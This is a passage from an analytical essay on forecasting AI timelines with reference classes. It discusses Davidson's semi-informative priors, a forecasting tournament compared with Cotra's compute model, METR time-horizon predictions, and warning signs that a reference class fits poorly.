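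Davidson's four classes show a trade-off between data quality and relevance. He thought the conjectures had the best data but were the least informative about AGI. He considered the ambitious technologies the most informative, but his list of them contains successes and leaves out many failed projects, which he tried to correct for in the cautious estimate. He combined the four by judgement rather than with a formula, and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle.

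The more the projects in a class vary in difficulty, the more each year of failure should lower the forecast, because failure is stronger evidence that this project is among the hardest. If AGI clearly belonged with a group of equally difficult projects, a forecaster could be confident of its difficulty from the start, and 50 years of failure would change little. Davidson represents this confidence with a number, *v*. If the yearly chance starts at 1/*N*, it falls to 1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*) after *n* years of failure. Starting from 1/100, fifty years of failure lower the chance to 1/105 if *v* is 10, to 1/150 if *v* is 1, and to 1/600 if *v* is 0.1. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1.

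Trials can also be counted by research inputs instead of calendar years. If AI research attracts people and computation faster than most fields do, more attempts fit into each year. Davidson counted each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial, and then each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computation. He then gave each of the three versions a weight of 30% and the possibility that AGI is impossible a weight of 10%. After he adjusted these weights for the failures up to 2020, the combined probability was about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% for 2036.

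More optimistic assumptions about the early years can lower a forecast. Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* gives the example of someone who starts with 20% on AGI being impossible and 80% on Laplace's rule. Laplace's rule makes the long run of failure so surprising that by 2020 impossibility holds more than 90% of the weight, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is below 2%. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 instead of Laplace's 1/2, impossibility holds only 29% of the weight, and the chance rises to 6.3%. The same can happen with any set of weighted classes, because a class that predicted success too early soon loses weight.

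Critics have objected mainly to the choice of classes. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the method, notes that the method depends heavily on a subjective selection of classes. Davidson's reviewers proposed other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply, and the long delay between Charles Babbage's plans for a computer and Alan Turing's time. Davidson did not work out what these would imply, but he did test much earlier starting dates, since people have arguably always wanted to automate their work. Starting in 5000 BC, and weighting each year by its technological progress, lowers his central estimate from 4.2% to about 3%. The starting date therefore matters less than the class used to set the first-trial probability.

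A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking* went further and called the method useless, because AI research had no clear first trial to which anyone could assign a probability. Davidson partly answers this objection by choosing the length of a trial and its probability together, so it makes almost no difference whether a trial lasts a year or ten minutes. It is harder to answer whether research resembles repeated draws. If AGI needs several advances in sequence, the chance should be low at first and rise as researchers make them. Davidson modelled such sequences and obtained similar figures for 2036, but his models assume nothing about how many steps researchers had already completed.

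Davidson sometimes adjusted his inputs to give reasonable-looking probabilities of AGI, which is a more serious problem for a forecaster trying to avoid reference class tennis. He said so openly, and it is sensible to reject inputs with absurd consequences. But a person's sense of which probabilities look reasonable may be the opinion that the reference classes were supposed to correct. He also acknowledged that knowing AGI had not arrived may have influenced his range for the first-trial probability, in which case the range was too cautious.

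The method also ignores everything that AI systems have learned to do. Davidson calculated that his 8% for 2036 would fall to about 4% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2028, however impressive that year's systems were. He intended the figure as a starting point that other evidence could change, which is a reasonable way to use it. But the progress of the 2020s is such strong evidence about AI's capabilities that a forecast made after it should put little weight on the starting point.

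### How earlier forecasts have fared

Research on technology forecasting has concentrated on methods. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) searched for work published between 1990 and 2022 and narrowed 5,498 results to 25 studies that extrapolated trends, to see how researchers had used such methods and for which technologies. Growth curves and time-series models had stayed popular, and hybrids with machine learning were newer. They report that no method is generally accepted as the best and that more evidence is needed to show whether the hybrids are better. The lack of an accepted best method fits the hindcasts by Nagy and colleagues, in which errors varied far more between technologies than between formulas.

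AI forecasts have a shorter record, and some of it concerns the inputs to AI progress rather than the results. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. They predicted the price of computing, the cost of the largest AI experiment, and the further gain in efficiency over AlexNet. Rose Hadshar and the institute compared the superforecasters' median predictions with Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimates for a model of when enough computation would be available for transformative AI.

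By 2023, new Epoch AI estimates of hardware prices and training costs indicated that some of the tournament's forecasts were already inaccurate. The participants had made them two years after Cotra made hers, and for an earlier date, so they had more information and a shorter period to forecast. Asking good general forecasters a narrow, measurable question is evidently not enough to make their forecasts about AI reliable.

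When Hadshar and the institute put the predictions of the tournament's superforecasters into Cotra's model, it gave a 35% chance of enough computation for transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The superforecasters themselves were more sceptical. In the main tournament, their median answer to the related question of whether economic growth would exceed 15% by 2100 was 2.75%, compared with 19% for the experts. They may have had good reasons to reject the model. But two forecasters who agree about chips can still reach very different conclusions if one starts from trends in computing and the other from the history of economic growth.

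Cotra's inputs depended heavily on which precedents she chose. For hardware, she had to choose between a slow trend from 2008 to 2018 and a faster one that had lasted much longer and survived several changes in technology. She considered the recent trend more informative for the near future, but did not want to extrapolate ten years of data over a period several times as long. For algorithms, she started from Grace's survey and the progress of image classifiers since AlexNet, then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can more directly improve performance on a narrow task with a clear test. Most later estimates of algorithmic progress in language models are faster than the rate for image classifiers, so her adjustment seems so far to have gone in the wrong direction, although nobody can yet measure efficiency on the transformative task she had in mind.

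A forecast of time horizons gives a clearer test. In January 2026, a forecaster who later joined METR predicted what the best 50% time horizon on software tasks would be at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best measured horizon at the time was about five hours. In February, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) says the January forecast was already much too conservative and gives a new guess of more than 100 hours.

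The February measurement of 12 hours was only half the forecast's median, and it was very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The forecaster had other reasons for revising the forecast. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once, and AI agents had completed some well-specified projects, such as a C compiler, that would take people weeks or months. Later evidence supports an upward revision. If GPT-6 Astra did reach 40 hours, a working week, in September, AI was already at the top of the original range. At one doubling every 110 days, 40 hours would become about 80 by the end of December, between the revised guess and the original median.

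The forecaster reached the original median of 24 hours by starting from the long-run trend and raising the result because recent progress might be faster. Starting from five hours in mid-January, the doubling time since 2019 leads to about 17 hours at the end of the year. The doubling time since 2024, as METR had measured it on its old tasks, leads to about 47 hours. On a logarithmic scale, 24 is only about a third of the way from 17 to 47, so the low forecast came largely from the weight on older data.

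Neither the tournament nor this forecast isolates the effect of the reference class. The forecasters in Hadshar's comparison differed in information, timing and method as well as in their choice of precedents. Theising and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect by comparing classes built from different characteristics of the same firms, but they were predicting sales. A proper test for technologies would keep the starting data and the formula fixed and change only the class.

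The time horizons allow one small test of this kind. Starting from five hours in January, the trend over the longer record gives about 12 hours by mid-September, and the trend since 2024 gives about 24. The reported figure was 40 hours, so the first forecast was too low by a factor of 3.4 and the second by a factor of 1.7. The recent class did better, but this is one comparison over eight months, and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. A dozen such tests on different measures and dates would be much more useful than further argument about how to weight the classes.

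### Signs that a grouping is failing

A run of errors in the same direction is the clearest sign that a reference class is a poor fit. If a class gives well-calibrated forecasts, an outcome should exceed the 80th percentile one time in five, so three independent outcomes in a row would do so less than 1% of the time. Five independent outcomes in a row would land above the median about 3% of the time. One new model that beats the forecasts on five benchmarks is not enough to reject the class, because those five outcomes are not independent.

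When errors are too large in both directions, the class may have the right average but too narrow a spread, as in the simple version of Farmer and Lafond's model. The remedy is to widen the margin of error rather than switch to a faster or slower class.

A forecaster can test a reference class before any outcome is known by removing its members one at a time and seeing how much the estimate changes. Removing Bixby's planning problem, the most extreme of the ten software records, lowers their average log rate only from 0.34 to 0.30, so the average depends little on that record. Some estimates of catch-up progress in AI fail this check badly because one or two unusually efficient models determine the slope of the fitted line.

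Sometimes a measure stops working while the reference class is still useful, as happened when models became too capable for METR's older tasks. Planned Obsolescence argues that a team can divide tasks that take a month or more into shorter pieces, so an AI system that handles each piece and keeps good records might complete the whole project. A sudden rise in time horizons would then be weak evidence of faster progress.

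A reference class can also become less relevant when whatever made its members similar disappears. AI's record since 2012 comes from years in which training computation grew quickly and people did nearly all the research. A forecaster who relies on that record should write down beforehand what would show that those conditions have ended, such as two years without growth in the largest training runs. Otherwise, the forecaster may notice the change only after the forecast has gone wrong.

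Forecasters should be most suspicious of a reference class whose membership changes after each forecasting error, whether through the AI effect or by declaring a fast model a special case. Keeping the original list and scoring both versions shows whether the revision improved the predictions or only removed past errors from the record.
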